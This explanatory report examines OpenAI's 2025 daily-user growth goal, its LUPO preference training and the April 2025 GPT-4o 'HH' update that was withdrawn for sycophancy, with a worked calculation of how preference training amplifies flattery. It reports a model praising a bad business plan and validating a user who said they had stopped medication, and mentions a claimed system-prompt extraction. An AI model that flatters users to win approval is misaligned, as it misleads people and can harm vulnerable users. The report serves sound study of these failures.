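# Daily-user goals and growth pressure at OpenAI in 2025: what was reported and whether it shaped ChatGPT's behaviour

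## What was reported and what a daily-user goal measures

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced in October 2025 that 800 million people used it each week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" that same month, an internal alert that moves staff to one urgent priority. He told all employees in a message that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked from the message set out goals, including a 5% rise before the end of the year in daily active users, the number of different people who use ChatGPT on a given day.

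Consumer software companies routinely set targets like this 5% goal, but this one drew attention because of an update OpenAI had released in April 2025. Users in trials had come back to the update more often, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people absurdly. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this is inaccurate or bad for the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look preferable without being any better.

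OpenAI says publicly that it builds ChatGPT to be useful. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at "whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable inference for most products, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and the daily user count goes up either way.

### Three reports and what they rest on

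In October 2025 The Information, a subscription site covering the technology business, published the earliest of the three main reports, "OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era", by Kalley Huang, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo. Much of the article concerns staff who had come to OpenAI from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The reporters counted about 630 of them on LinkedIn, roughly a fifth of the company. The article also claimed more broadly that OpenAI's strategies had come to resemble Meta's. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2025), which quotes the article at length, that claim was based on conversations with seven current and former employees. In a reply about hiring, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wants "diverse perspectives" and open debate.

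The article's most important claim for ChatGPT's behaviour concerns the research team. *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, The Decoder's news summary of the article, reports signs that growth targets were beginning to influence post-training, the stage after initial training in which developers shape how a model typically responds. According to the summary, the goal was to have people log in daily and not just weekly or monthly. The summary paraphrases the claim and does not say how many employees were behind it. The Decoder also calls the effect easy to spot, since ChatGPT now often answers a single request with several follow-up suggestions. That looks like The Decoder's own inference, and not a strong one, because a developer might add follow-up suggestions to help people.

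The New York Times report of November 2025 draws on the most sources. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs. The two groups supplied different information. On the record, Turley said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, and Wong confirmed that the company watches whether users return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, discussed emerging problems and safety work. None of these four mentions the 5% goal in the article.

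Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, as sources for the Code Orange message. The sentences about the memo follow directly, with no separate attribution, so presumably the same four people described it. The article does not name the memo's author, list its other goals, give the starting number for the 5% or include a denial from OpenAI.

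The Times described the memo without reproducing it, and no copy appears to be public. Later coverage adds no evidence because it leads back to the Times report. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's code red crisis memo teases new model and ads in ChatGPT* credits the Times for the goal, while eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* mentions the October alert "according to reports". Four people with access to the message is good sourcing for a leak, and there is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but outsiders cannot check the newspaper's description against the memo.

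In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported on a different document in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. It was a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. They quote him as wanting to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". User signals are data from users' reactions, such as thumbs up or down and choices between two answers, which a developer can use to train or select models. According to the Journal, the approach had significantly raised engagement on internal dashboards that track daily active users. One person who worked on the model called the rise a "wow" bump, but the remark comes without a figure, so the size of the rise is unclear.

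A reader, ziyunli, posted excerpts from the same article in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. In them, people involved in model training told the Journal that OpenAI's internal name for part of this work was LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training.

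The three reports support one another less than their source counts suggest. Some unnamed employees may well have spoken to more than one newsroom, so outsiders can't add the seven sources to the forty and count them all as separate. The reports also cover different things. The Times describes a target, the Journal describes a kind of training data and a measured result, and The Information describes a shift of priorities inside the research team. All three indicate that growth mattered more at OpenAI in 2025 than some of its staff liked, but the 5% figure comes from the Times.

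### What a daily count includes

Daily active users, or DAU, is a count of people. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe and someone who talks to it for five hours each add one to the day's total. Weekly active users, or WAU, is the number of different people who use a product at least once in a given week, and it is the figure OpenAI usually publishes. An identity connects the two:

average DAU over a week = WAU × d / 7

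Here d is the mean number of days a week on which a weekly user is active, between 1 and 7. The identity holds because a person who came on three days appears three times in the sum of the seven daily counts from Monday to Sunday, so that sum is WAU × d. Dividing it by seven gives the daily average.

If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users who each used it on an average of 3.5 days a week (d = 3.5), it would average 800 million × 3.5 / 7 = 400 million daily users. A 5% rise would bring that to 420 million. OpenAI could reach that figure with the same 800 million people if d rose to 3.675, or about one extra day of use per person every six weeks. It could also grow to 840 million weekly users with d unchanged, or combine the two.

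The second route is harder than it looks because new users may use ChatGPT less often than existing ones. If the 40 million newcomers each use it on only one day a week, they add fewer than 6 million daily users on average, not 20 million. Reaching the goal would take 140 million such people. A company that wants more daily users therefore has good reason to care about habit, although it can also advertise, enter new countries or fix a slow app. A target of 5% does not by itself imply any change in how the model talks. In this case, the evidence for such a change is Turley's reported complaint that the safer version was not connecting with users.

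Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as the next day or week. Better next-day retention tends to raise d, and better next-week retention helps keep the weekly total from falling. OpenAI does not publish these rates. *The WAU effect*, an essay on the mobile-app trade blog Mobile Dev Memo, argues that ChatGPT's retention is probably quite low and that a weekly count helps to hide this. On this account, a company can time new models to draw lapsed users back, which raises the weekly figure more than it would a monthly one. The argument is plausible, but it is an inference from OpenAI's choice of measure and is not based on internal data.

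The same essay puts ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users at the start of October 2025 and 899 million at the start of December, a rise of 12%. If d had stayed constant, daily users would also have risen by 12%, more than twice the reported 5% goal. Perhaps d was falling, as it would if most new users were occasional ones. Or perhaps the 5% was on top of growth that OpenAI already expected, or was counted from a later date. We can't tell which without the memo.

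The time people spend using a product is not part of the identity. If every user stayed twice as long but came on the same days, DAU would not change. Longer sessions affect DAU only if they make someone more likely to open the app on another day.

User numbers and time spent can move in opposite directions. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) summarises a leaked investor call in which Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, acknowledged that time spent had declined slightly after OpenAI restricted content in early August. Weekly users had grown from 250 million in September 2024 to over 800 million. The headline calls this a growth slowdown, but the decline Friar reportedly acknowledged was in time spent. The digest relies on a newsletter's account of what one person on the call passed on, so the details deserve some caution.

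Critics can cite a daily-user goal as evidence that OpenAI wanted people to make a habit of ChatGPT. To show that the company wanted them to stay for hours, critics would need a target for time spent, and the Times reported none.

### The missing daily figure

It is unclear what number the five per cent applies to, because OpenAI does not seem to have published a count of daily users for late 2025. The closest it came was in January 2026, when Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that both the weekly and the daily figures "continue to produce all-time highs", without giving a number for either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* makes clear that the daily figure of 2.5 billion OpenAI disclosed in 2025 counts prompts, and a few heavy users can send as many of those as a large number of light users.

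Google estimated for an antitrust case that ChatGPT had 160 million daily and 600 million monthly users in March 2025, according to Nerdschalk's *Google Reveals Gemini AI Has 350 Million Monthly Users Amid Court Testimony* (2025). On those figures, the average monthly user was active on about eight days of the month. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated over 240 million daily users at the end of 2025, counting only iPhone and Android devices, according to AIgazine's *ChatGPT reaches 256.79M daily users in new record*.

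Similarweb's number and the roughly 900 million weekly users in December imply that d was at least 1.9. The true value would be higher because the estimate leaves out people who use ChatGPT only on a computer. This calculation combines one firm's estimate with another firm's announcement, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. Still, it suggests that the 5% goal meant about 12 million more daily users, or somewhat more.

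OpenAI filed a stock-market prospectus confidentially in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The prospectus might eventually provide daily user figures, but the company has continued to announce weekly ones. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian news item that relays Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and over 1.2 billion later in the year.

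### Influence on training and influence on release

Even if the Times described the goal accurately, it would still be a line in a memo, and somebody would have to act on it before ChatGPT behaved any differently.

Post-training is one place where a company could act on a daily-user goal. If developers reward the answers users prefer, the model learns to give such answers, including flattering ones. But a thumbs up shows only that someone liked an answer, whereas DAU counts the people who used the product on a given day. A team could train on approval without any user target in mind, and the Journal's sources describe LUPO as training on approval. Evidence that daily-user goals influenced training would have to connect those goals to the signals engineers chose or the weight they gave them.

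OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has rejected that connection. TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025) summarises an August 2025 interview in which he treated optimising for daily active users as a risk, and growth in their number as a by-product of building the right things. The digest paraphrases Chen, so its exact wording is not strong evidence, and the interview took place two months before the Code Orange.

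A goal can also take effect after training. Developers often finish several versions of a model and run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their behaviour. If the company then releases the version that brings the most people back, that measure has determined what the public gets, even if nobody trained any version to bring users back. Showing that this happened requires evidence about the release decision, including what the test results were, who objected, and why the objection failed.

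A goal set in October 2025 cannot explain an update released that April, though an older and less formal pressure for growth might. This report therefore examines evidence from 2023 onwards to see whether goals for getting people to use ChatGPT and come back to it influenced how OpenAI trained its models, and whether they influenced which model it released.

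## 2023 to March 2025: usage becomes a goal and user feedback enters training

Some OpenAI staff objected when the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the move was "controversial at the time". Until then, employees had judged a project by whether its demonstration impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had, and by his account they asked why it would matter whether anyone used the product. Turley, who had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, had joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. He got the usage figures he wanted, and OpenAI later bought the measurement firm.

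This account comes from Turley, who won the argument. It makes his colleagues seem indifferent to users, but some of them may have had a better reason to object, for example that people tend to try to raise a number they all watch. Still, a company with a hit product would normally count its users. Hourly figures help engineers work out how many computers they need, and weekly figures show whether people keep using a chatbot after the novelty wears off.

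By April 2025, according to the Times, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become "an important measuring stick" for OpenAI. About two years earlier, some researchers had thought it pointless to count this. Two internal documents from 2024 help explain the change.

### A billion weekly users and the toothbrush test

The earlier one was a long memo that Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive, wrote shortly after he joined OpenAI as chief product officer. According to the article in The Information that Parekh quotes, Weil wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly active users and to pass the "toothbrush test", a term that Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, coined for products people use every day. Page's own version of the test also required the product to make your life better.

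EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s path to 1 billion users* gives 100 million weekly users for November 2023 and 300 million for December 2024, which means usage doubled about every eight months. At that rate, ChatGPT would have grown from 250 million weekly users in September 2024 to a billion around the beginning of 2026. Weil was therefore asking OpenAI to sustain its existing growth rate, and ChatGPT came fairly close to doing so.

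The toothbrush test was more demanding because it required people to form a habit, whereas a company can get to a billion weekly users by reaching more people. If a billion people each used ChatGPT two days a week, it would average about 286 million daily users, compared with a billion if they all used it every day, as they use a toothbrush. This part of the memo is the closest forerunner of the daily-user goal that the Times reported for October 2025.

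Some executives disliked the memo. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly felt that its "naked emphasis on simply increasing users" was the wrong strategy and that OpenAI should attract users by building a quality product. Weil joined in June 2024 and Murati left that September, so the disagreement probably dates from that summer. This account comes from one former employee and the wording is The Information's, so I would not put much weight on the exact phrasing.

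According to the reporting, Weil and Murati both wanted a great many people to use ChatGPT, but Weil treated the number of users as the target, while Murati expected it to follow from a good product. The two goals usually favour the same changes, because improvements bring people back. The difference matters when a change brings people back without improving the product, because only a team with a user target has a reason to release it. Mark Chen, the research chief, described growth as a by-product in August 2025, which is closer to Murati's reported position than to Weil's.

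Weil's memo is evidence that OpenAI's product leadership had this ambition and that other executives resisted it. The reporting on the memo does not cover how OpenAI trained its models.

Resistance continued after Murati left. At the start of 2025, an employee-led task force surveyed staff about whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's, and later broadened the survey to large technology companies in general. It asked what had been good and bad about the culture at their previous workplaces and whether OpenAI was recreating any of it. One current employee told The Information about the survey. Its results are not public, so it's hard to say how many people shared the worry.

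### The strategy document for the first half of 2025

The other document is much better evidence, because outsiders can read part of it. The Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2025), a list of court exhibits from the antitrust case against Google, includes a document titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy" (H1 means the first half of the year). It is dated 2 December 2024, and the department posted it on 23 April 2025. Journalists noticed it at the end of May and could quote only the unredacted parts.

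OpenAI planned to start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that would know its user and help with anything a capable person with a computer could do. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* quotes a passage describing an assistant with "broad skills for daily tasks that are tedious" and deep expertise in difficult tasks, starting with coding. The everyday examples include managing calendars, sending emails, finding a home and joining a gym. Some of these would affect the number of daily users much more than others, since most people look for a home once every few years, while someone who hands over their calendar and email to ChatGPT will probably open it most mornings.

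Ten months before the Code Orange, OpenAI was already explicitly aiming to increase daily use of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that the company planned two "moats", or advantages that rivals would struggle to copy, to boost daily usage and make ChatGPT clearly the better assistant. In the document describing the plan, the expected results are legible, but black bars cover the methods.

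The bars also cover parts of the most interesting line, which a blogger, manton (2025), quoted with jokes in the gaps. In the legible parts, OpenAI's long-term growth depends on something, and "For H1, our top focus is" something else. The hidden words might be about daily users, but they could as easily be about coding or search, so any number of daily users that people attribute to this document is a guess. 9to5Mac quotes a similar fragment, in which OpenAI expects to "reach less engaged users" and to "keep an eye on" something under another bar. That might be how often newcomers return, which product managers would naturally worry about, but it could equally be the cost of serving them.

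At least one published guess about the redacted text is wrong, because two publications named different companies. OpenAI had named one company as its biggest threat for 2025 because that company could build a similar assistant into its existing products. The Decoder thought this was probably xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Laptop Mag's *An internal OpenAI doc reveals exactly how ChatGPT may become your "super-assistant"* (2025) concluded that it had to be Meta, partly because of the length of the redaction.

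The visible text is clearer about why OpenAI wanted so much usage. Laptop Mag quotes a plan to create "enough monetizable demand to pursue these new models in H2". The Decoder takes "models" to mean revenue models, which OpenAI would test in the second half of 2025 once enough people were using ChatGPT. Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT’s goal is to be a ‘super assistant’*, a repost of an article from The Verge, adds OpenAI's remark that "growth and revenue won't line up forever". This plan to build an audience first and work out later how to make money from it is fairly normal for a consumer internet company.

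OpenAI also wrote in the document that it did not rely on advertising and that this gave it "flexibility on what to build". Turley made a related argument in August 2025, telling Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, because the product is free and people who like it subscribe. This seems broadly right about time spent, since OpenAI pays for the computing power that long conversations use, and a subscriber pays the same either way. The argument is much weaker for daily use, because people are more likely to pay for something they use every day, and the plan to build "monetizable demand" depended on getting people to use ChatGPT.

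Critics have paid more attention to the wider ambitions in the document. OpenAI counted other chatbots as competitors in the near term, and in the longer run "even interactions with real people". It wanted ChatGPT to help people "reflect and wind down" on solo walks. The Verge concludes that OpenAI wanted people to see ChatGPT as a companion and not just a tool. Futurism (2025) emphasises reliance in discussing the long list of errands. Both readings have some merit, but the solo walk comes at the end of a list that also includes recipes, restaurants and meeting notes. Interactions with real people also include phoning a friend who understands tax, a call ChatGPT could replace by giving good tax advice.

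The passages that journalists quoted describe getting people to use ChatGPT daily by having it do more for them, through an OpenAI search index, web tools and access from other companies' devices. They do not mention post-training or user feedback. On this evidence alone, the view that OpenAI pursued daily use by making ChatGPT more useful would look quite plausible.

### LUPO and the jump in daily users

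By then, OpenAI's researchers were also training models on what users liked, using the method that the Wall Street Journal reported under the name LUPO. Each time a user chose between two answers, OpenAI recorded the request, the chosen answer and the other answer. It used these records to train GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 and then updated several times.

Schechner and colleagues report that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of "things like science or reasoning". "Prerelease" could mean before May 2024 or before a later update, so the date of these versions is uncertain. Besides the "wow" bump in daily users, the article reports that the model did very well on LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

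LM Arena provides less independent support than it may seem to. The site ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. OpenAI had trained its model on millions of choices between two answers, so it is not surprising that the model won contests decided the same way. The ranking confirms that the training worked on people outside ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether they preferred the answers for good reasons.

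Users in these comparisons weren't choosing whether to come back the next day, so the rise in daily users suggests that training on approval also increased how often people returned. This is the most direct reported link between a training method and the daily count, and it comes from people involved in the work. But we don't know how carefully OpenAI separated the effect of LUPO from other changes. The daily count can also rise because of a new feature or the start of the school term. A randomised comparison between versions would be much better evidence.

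I don't think the Journal's figures show that the model was flattering people, even though it drew more of them back without getting better at reasoning. Tests of science and reasoning measure whether a model can solve hard problems, and most people do not go to ChatGPT with hard problems. They want an email that sounds right, or an explanation they can follow. Training on users' choices could make a model clearer, better organised and less long-winded without raising its scores on those tests. It could also make the model agree with people more. Either change could produce the reported figures, so somebody would have had to measure flattery directly to tell them apart.

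Some staff warned about this kind of training, according to the Journal. The concern predated ChatGPT. In 2020, OpenAI supplied its language model to Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many Replika users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought the arrangement was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks", and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

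She said this in 2025, with hindsight. But the dispute over Replika is on record from years earlier, so OpenAI must have known that people might return to a chatbot for reasons that were bad for them.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

OpenAI has not published its exact method for LUPO, but the standard method of training on such choices is public. A short calculation shows why the standard method might exaggerate whatever users like.

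Developers first turn the choices into scores. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model for contests between pairs. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a user preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to assign scores that match users' recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose that A and B contain the same information but A also flatters the user, and that users choose A 55% of the time. Solving the equation for the difference gives

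rA − rB = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The next step is to train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If developers asked for nothing else, the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number β sets how heavy that penalty is. Suppose the original model gave the flattering answer half the time, and write p for how often the trained model gives it. Training looks for the p that maximises

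p × rA + (1 − p) × rB − β × [p × ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.5)]

The first two terms are the average score. The square brackets contain a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as p moves away from it. At the best value of p, a tiny further increase would add exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

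p / (1 − p) = exp((rA − rB) / β)

The left side is the odds of a flattering answer, which were 1 to 1 before training. With β = 0.05, they rise to exp(0.20 / 0.05), or about 55 to 1. That makes p about 98%, so the trained model flatters about 98 times in 100, although users chose flattery 55 times in 100.

This is because exp(rA − rB) equals the odds that users chose A, 0.55 / 0.45 or about 1.22, and training raises those odds to the power 1/β, which is 20 when β = 0.05. The model would flatter people exactly as often as they chose flattery only if β were 1. The table gives p for other values of β.

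| Users who choose the flattering answer | p if β = 1 | p if β = 0.2 | p if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |

With enough comparisons, even a 51% preference can be clearly distinguished from chance. Chance typically shifts the result by about 1.6 percentage points in a thousand comparisons, enough to hide a preference that small, but by only about 0.05 points in a million. OpenAI was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, so its reward model could have learned even a slight user preference for flattery.

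People who don't like flattery get it too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual methods of training on preferences largely aim at the population average and overlook individual differences. In the example, people chose the plain answer 45 times out of 100, but the trained model hardly ever gives it. Some of those choices may have come from people who chose the flattering answer on other days, but that is hardly better, because they would still sometimes have wanted a plain answer and could no longer get one.

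OpenAI offers outside developers a version of this technique. In its developer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, each training example consists of a request, a preferred answer and a non-preferred one, the same three parts that a click in ChatGPT produces. The method skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum. The guide recommends it for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. This doesn't show what OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but it makes the flat science results less surprising, because OpenAI recommends this kind of data for improving manner and emphasis rather than for teaching a model subjects such as physics.

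The calculation leaves out that flattery comes in degrees, that reward models make mistakes, and that developers combine several rewards and usually stop training well before the optimum. If a second reward, for honesty, favoured the plain answer by 0.20, it would cancel the first and return the model to an even split. If it favoured the plain answer by only 0.10, p would still be about 88% with β = 0.05. Training on users' choices therefore does not have to produce a flatterer, but someone has to measure flattery and counter it strongly enough. How strongly OpenAI countered it became a practical question with the April 2025 update.

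None of these formulas includes the number of daily users. A growth goal can still influence training through decisions such as how much weight to give users' choices and whether to keep a method after seeing the numbers on the dashboard rise. The reports on LUPO establish that the numbers rose and that people noticed, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone chose the weights because of the rise.

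### Training a chatbot on engagement itself

A developer who wanted more daily users could train a model directly on signs that people stay or return, rather than on which answers they prefer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes an experiment of this kind on Chai Research's app, where people chat with AI characters for entertainment.

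The researchers started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained a reward model on labels that the app collected automatically from users' behaviour, such as whether a conversation continued after a given reply, so users didn't have to rate anything. When a user wrote a message, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the system used the reward model to score them and rejected those with low scores. Choosing among drafts was enough to have an effect without changing the chatbot's own training.

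In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the system increased average conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. These two measures do not necessarily rise together. The retention increase is relative, so if 20 out of 100 new users had come back before, more than 26 would come back with the new system.

The Chai experiment shows that as early as 2023 a chatbot company with modest resources could raise retention by training on user behaviour. It does not measure how much OpenAI could have gained. People open Chai to be entertained, so a longer conversation is much closer to what they want than it is for someone who needs help with a spreadsheet. GPT-J also produced many bad replies, and part of the improvement may have come from filtering out nonsense. Irvine and colleagues said openly that engagement was their aim. None of the three main reports on OpenAI describes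 it training a model on whether users came back.

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what heavy use of ChatGPT is associated with. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users fared worst on average, mentally and socially. The researchers had expected the new voice mode to make a difference, but it didn't.

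This does not prove that ChatGPT made anyone worse off. Lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, which would produce the same pattern even if it had no effect on them or helped a little. But the pattern counts against the idea that returning users are a sign of a useful product, at least among the heaviest users. A count of daily active users could not have shown this pattern, because it does not measure how long each person uses ChatGPT.

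## April 2025: the GPT-4o update that users returned to more often

In April 2025, users in trials of a new version of GPT-4o liked its answers and came back to it more often, but some of the OpenAI specialists responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

### How OpenAI chose HH

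Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the most detailed account of how OpenAI selected the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping for improvements in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

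All the finalists had scored well on intelligence and safety, so they probably differed more in manner than in ability. If so, the A/B tests largely decided ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI had relied on users' preferences in this way before. In the August 2024 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, the company announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer in experiments, and admitted that it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed.

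Nobody has published the size of HH's lead, and in a trial with many users even a small lead would have been statistically significant.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of the team told the Times that HH "felt off". It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

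The release notes for 25 April may describe the same trait more favourably. OpenAI wrote that it had made "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds, so that it was more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. The same behaviour could count as proactive or as too eager to keep talking, depending on whether the user wanted the extra conversation.

### Complaints and the return to GG

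Users began posting examples at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts one in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law cites a worse case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

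Some of these users were baiting the chatbot, so the examples don't show how often ordinary people got such answers. But ChatGPT couldn't distinguish jokes from sincere messages, so someone who really had stopped taking medication might have got the same reply.

Users could have preferred HH on average in the trial even if many disliked it, which may explain why it was hated after release. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 55% of them had preferred HH and 45% had preferred the older version, HH would have won the trial easily while disappointing 225 million people. Complaints from a tiny fraction of them would have been enough to fill social media. Praise may also please people at first but annoy them after a few days, which a short trial would miss.

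On the day the release finished, Altman agreed with a user who had written that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Two days later, in a post that Fortune quotes in full, he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

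Late that Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the change. The old ones told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new ones told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Pliny's claim is unconfirmed, but Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

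New instructions didn't fix the problem, so bad instructions can't have been the only cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that once developers have trained a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can't simply be switched off. On Monday OpenAI started to replace HH itself, which took about 24 hours.

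OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released on 27 March, and told users that they now had a model with "more balanced behavior". GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but Altman's criticism of sycophancy in "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" covers GG too. A February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

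According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back no further than GG because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, but the release notes list no new version of GPT-4o after the rollback, so GG was apparently the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than three months later. Lawsuits over harm to users have since drawn attention to this period.

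The problem may have started before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out only at the end of that month, so some of these people had probably been talking to an earlier version. HH was bad enough to be widely noticed, but it seems to have been the worst stage of a problem that began earlier.

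### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) goes into much more detail.

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

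For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible to try because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes reward agreement too. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not explain what that signal measures.

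Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, and an example with invented numbers shows how engineers could approve every change and still get a bad result. Suppose the primary signal scores a plain answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 towards flattery. The plain answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 after all three. Under the formula for preference training in the previous section, with β = 0.05 and the same starting point, the model would flatter people about 3% of the time after one change and 77% of the time after all three.

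Others at OpenAI gave much the same explanation. The teams that met in a "war room" on the Monday concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, told Reddit users that the flattery was unintentional and that overweighting signals such as thumbs up had been a mistake. All these accounts come from inside the company, and OpenAI has not released the weights or data that would let others check them.

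It is less clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's second post-mortem, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had collected these ratings for years but seemed to be using them in this way for the first time. However, OpenAI's first post-mortem described them as part of how it generally teaches its models. OpenAI had also reportedly trained earlier versions on choices between paired answers, a method called LUPO. The April update therefore probably added or increased a reward for approval, rather than using approval in training for the first time.

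### Why the review did not stop it

OpenAI said it checks a model in four ways before release. It runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations, has experts talk to it, tests it for dangerous answers, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test.

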